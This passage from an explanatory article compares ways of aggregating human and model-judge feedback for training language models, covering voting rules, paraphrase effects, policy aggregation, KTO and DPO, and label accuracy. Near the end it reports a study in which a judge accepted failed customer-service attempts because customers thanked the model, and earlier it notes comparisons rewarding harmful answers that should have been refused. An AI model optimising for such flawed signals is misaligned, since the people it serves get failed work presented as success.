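Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, which can distort a Borda count. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of w, and raters choose at random between w and each paraphrase. Each paraphrase adds two wins to x's total and an average of 2.5 to w's. The totals rise from 12 to 18 for x and from 11 to an average of 18.5 for w, so w takes the lead on average, although nobody's opinion of w or x has changed. If every rater found a paraphrase slightly worse than w, adding just one would put w ahead by 16 to 14.

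Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs in crowded regions. If w and its three paraphrases share the weight of one answer, x regains its lead. The guarantee applies when raters split almost evenly between almost identical outputs, so it doesn't cover a paraphrase that everyone finds worse. The correction also requires the developer to choose a measure of similarity between outputs.

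Copies can also affect the other rules. Under plurality, if one of w's three supporters prefers a paraphrase of w, w drops to two votes and ties with x. Under Copeland's rule, copies can change the order when majorities form a cycle. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each has one win. Adding a slightly worse copy of b gives a and b a second win, while c still has one. Approval counts and grades for other answers stay the same, as long as reading the copies doesn't change the raters' standards.

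#### The line between acceptable and unacceptable

Comparisons can reward harmful answers because they don't show whether any answer in a set is good. Suppose a developer uses GRPO and all eight answers in a group recommend harmful treatments. Every approval share is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With comparisons, the least harmful answer gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. That may be useful early in training, when the model can't yet produce better answers, but it is risky if the model should have refused.

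#### Grades

Averaging grades works like approval with more levels. If every rater grades answer x at least as high as answer y, x has the higher average unless every rater gives both the same grade, in which case they tie. Such ties are less likely on a scale from 0 to 10 than with a yes-or-no question, provided that raters use the whole scale. The model judge that gave 95.5% of its plans a 10 did not do so.

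Average grades also depend on how each person uses the scale. The two raters who dislike w each gave it a 4. If they had given w a 1 and z a 0, w's average would have dropped from 7.6 to 6.4, below y's, even though nobody's ranking or approvals changed. Approval voting limits each rater to one vote on an answer, while grading can give more influence to raters who have strong feelings or habitually use extreme numbers.

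### Approving first, then comparing

A developer can rank outputs by number of approvals and use comparisons only to break ties. Within each tied group, raters compare every pair, and outputs that win more comparisons rank higher.

This rule restores Pareto efficiency if every rater judges every output, casts a sincere ballot and compares outputs consistently. Suppose every rater prefers x to y. Because the ballots are sincere, x has at least as many approvals as y. If x has more, it already ranks higher.

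If x and y have equal approvals, they belong to the same tied group. For any third output c in that group, a rater who prefers y to c must also prefer x to c, so x wins at least as many comparisons against c as y does. It also wins every comparison against y. With n raters, x therefore has at least n more wins than y and ranks above it.

In the burn example, raters only need to compare x with y. Answer w stays below both because two raters reject it. Acceptability therefore still comes first, as Brams and Sanver recommend.

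The savings shrink as the model improves. In the earlier calculation, all eight answers in a group were approved 77% of the time after training with β = 2. In those groups, each rater would have to compare all 28 pairs in addition to giving eight approvals. A rater with consistent preferences could instead rank all eight answers by merge sort, which takes at most 17 comparisons.

Training also needs numerical rewards, which a ranking doesn't provide. With five raters, unequal approval shares differ by at least 0.2, so the developer can add a smaller bonus without changing their order. A bonus of 0.1 for winning every comparison within a tied group would give x a reward of 1.1 and y a reward of 1. Since x starts out a third as likely as y, it overtakes y only if β exceeds about 11, so the bonus may be too small to make the policy favour x.

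The rule doesn't help when a mistake breaks the tie before the comparison. If one of the three raters in the original example presses thumbs down on A by accident, B leads by three approvals to two and nobody compares them. A simple variation is to compare all the outputs and add to each one's approval share some multiple of its share of comparisons won. This also respects unanimous preferences, because an output that every rater prefers to another is never behind it on approvals and is always ahead on comparisons. With a multiple greater than 1/3, A would beat B despite the mistake. The drawback is that an output with fewer approvals can now overtake one with more.

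Some developers already collect the necessary data. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two responses and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant. But its rewards come from a judge that compares every pair of responses in a group on a scale from −2 to +2, and each response's reward is its average margin. This resembles a Borda count that also measures how strong each preference is.

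### Voting on whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to a model's overall behaviour. It assumes that several people want different things from a system in the same environment, and that each person's reward function is known. The options are all possible policies, including those that act at random. There are infinitely many, so nobody can list or rank them one by one.

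Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The frequencies for all possible policies form a geometric shape, and a person's ranking of a policy depends on the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies they like less. Under their version of approval voting, a person approves a policy if they prefer it to at least a fraction α of all policies. With α = 0.9, everyone approves their top tenth. Plurality is the extreme case in which people approve only the policies they like best.

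Infinitely many policies can tie for the most approvals, and some may be worse for everyone than others. Alamdari and colleagues therefore choose the tied policy with the highest total reward. This guarantees Pareto efficiency, because any policy that was better for everyone would keep all the approvals and have a higher total. The same reasoning applies to approving and then comparing, but here the second step uses known rewards.

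A policy that everyone approves always exists if α is at most about 0.37, but finding the winner is NP-hard when α is above 7/8, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. For plurality, even a rough approximation is hard to find. Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, with one yes-or-no variable per person, which works for small groups.

In a simulation used to test the rules, a system could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time, and each of ten simulated people cared about a random subset of them. The Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well, was 0.20 for a policy that maximised total reward, 0.13 for approval with α = 0.9 and 0.10 for the Borda count. Plurality served one person perfectly and ignored almost everyone else. Maximising total reward did poorly on equality partly because some people's rewards were on a larger scale, a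 problem that also affects average grades.

### Training on yes-or-no labels and on pairs

The best-known method for training directly on yes-or-no labels is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. For pairs of responses, the usual method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy to favour the winner of each comparison. Neither needs a separate reward model. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes KTO and a close relative, BCO, as methods that can use a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response, even if no other response to that prompt has a label.

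KTO measures how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference model. Call the logarithm of this ratio ρ, and let ρ₀ be a baseline for the policy as a whole. With equal weights on approvals and rejections, an approved response adds σ(k(ρ − ρ₀)) to the quantity that training maximises, and a rejected one adds σ(k(ρ₀ − ρ)), where k controls sensitivity. If a share p of raters approve a response, its average contribution is

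(1 − p) + (2p − 1)σ(k(ρ − ρ₀)).

For a fixed baseline, this rises with ρ when p is above one half and falls when p is below it. KTO therefore pushes each response toward the majority's verdict, more strongly when the majority is larger. BCO takes logarithms of the σ terms, which makes the best value of ρ follow the log-odds of approval, so it keeps more of the information in the approval share. Neither method distinguishes x from y if everyone approves both.

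In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three programming models with KTO and DPO on the same pool of candidate programs. They labelled each program good if it passed its tests and bad otherwise. The table shows the share of problems the trained models solved on three benchmarks.

| Model | HumanEval: KTO / DPO | MBPP: KTO / DPO | BigCodeBench Hard: KTO / DPO |
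|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 70.1% / 69.5% | 64.8% / 66.4% | 6.1% / 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 87.8% / 85.4% | 74.1% / 74.1% | 11.5% / 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 79.3% / 79.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% | 12.2% / 11.5% |

Neither method consistently does better, as expected when preferences have only two levels. If all that matters is whether a program passes, a pair of one passing and one failing program contains the same information as two separate labels. The experiment doesn't cover cases like the burn answers, where raters prefer one acceptable answer to another.

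Many datasets of yes-or-no labels don't contain real approvals either. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the model LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 61,100 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with each winner marked "desirable" and each loser "undesirable". If a developer did this with the burn comparisons, x would be desirable in 12 of its 15 comparisons, w in 11, y in seven and z in none. These shares are the Borda count in another form. They put x above y, and KTO would make the model less likely to produce y because y loses more often than it wins, even though every rater approves it.

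Developers can also convert in the other direction, by collecting a score for each response and making pairs from the scores. *AIR* (2025) reports that this produced better DPO training data than asking a model judge to compare responses directly. Developers can therefore choose the form of the question separately from the form of the training objective.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, isolated the second choice by training on the same numerical scores in two ways. One method fitted the scores themselves, and the other the differences between scores for the same prompt. Taking differences cancels anything that shifts every score for a prompt equally, such as a judge's harshness about all medical answers.

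Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with three existing reward models. They fitted simple linear scorers to 800 of the prompts, then used them to pick responses to the other 200. With 512 scored responses per training prompt, fitting score differences instead of the scores themselves reduced the average shortfall from the best choice by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% for the three reward models. The advantage was clear with 64 or more responses. But in a simulation with no shifts between prompts, fitting the scores directly worked better, especially when the data contained few informative pairs. They conclude that neither method is always preferable.

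The accuracy of the labels can matter more than their form. Nechnech and colleagues replaced test results for individual functions with verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini. The verdicts matched the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, and training on them gave worse results.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied the opposite mistake. Small Qwen3 models performed tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, models trained on a larger share of failed attempts ended up performing worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. In a customer-service test, one judge read users' reactions, and 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Asking those customers to compare two attempts would probably not have helped,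 because they couldn't see whether either had succeeded.
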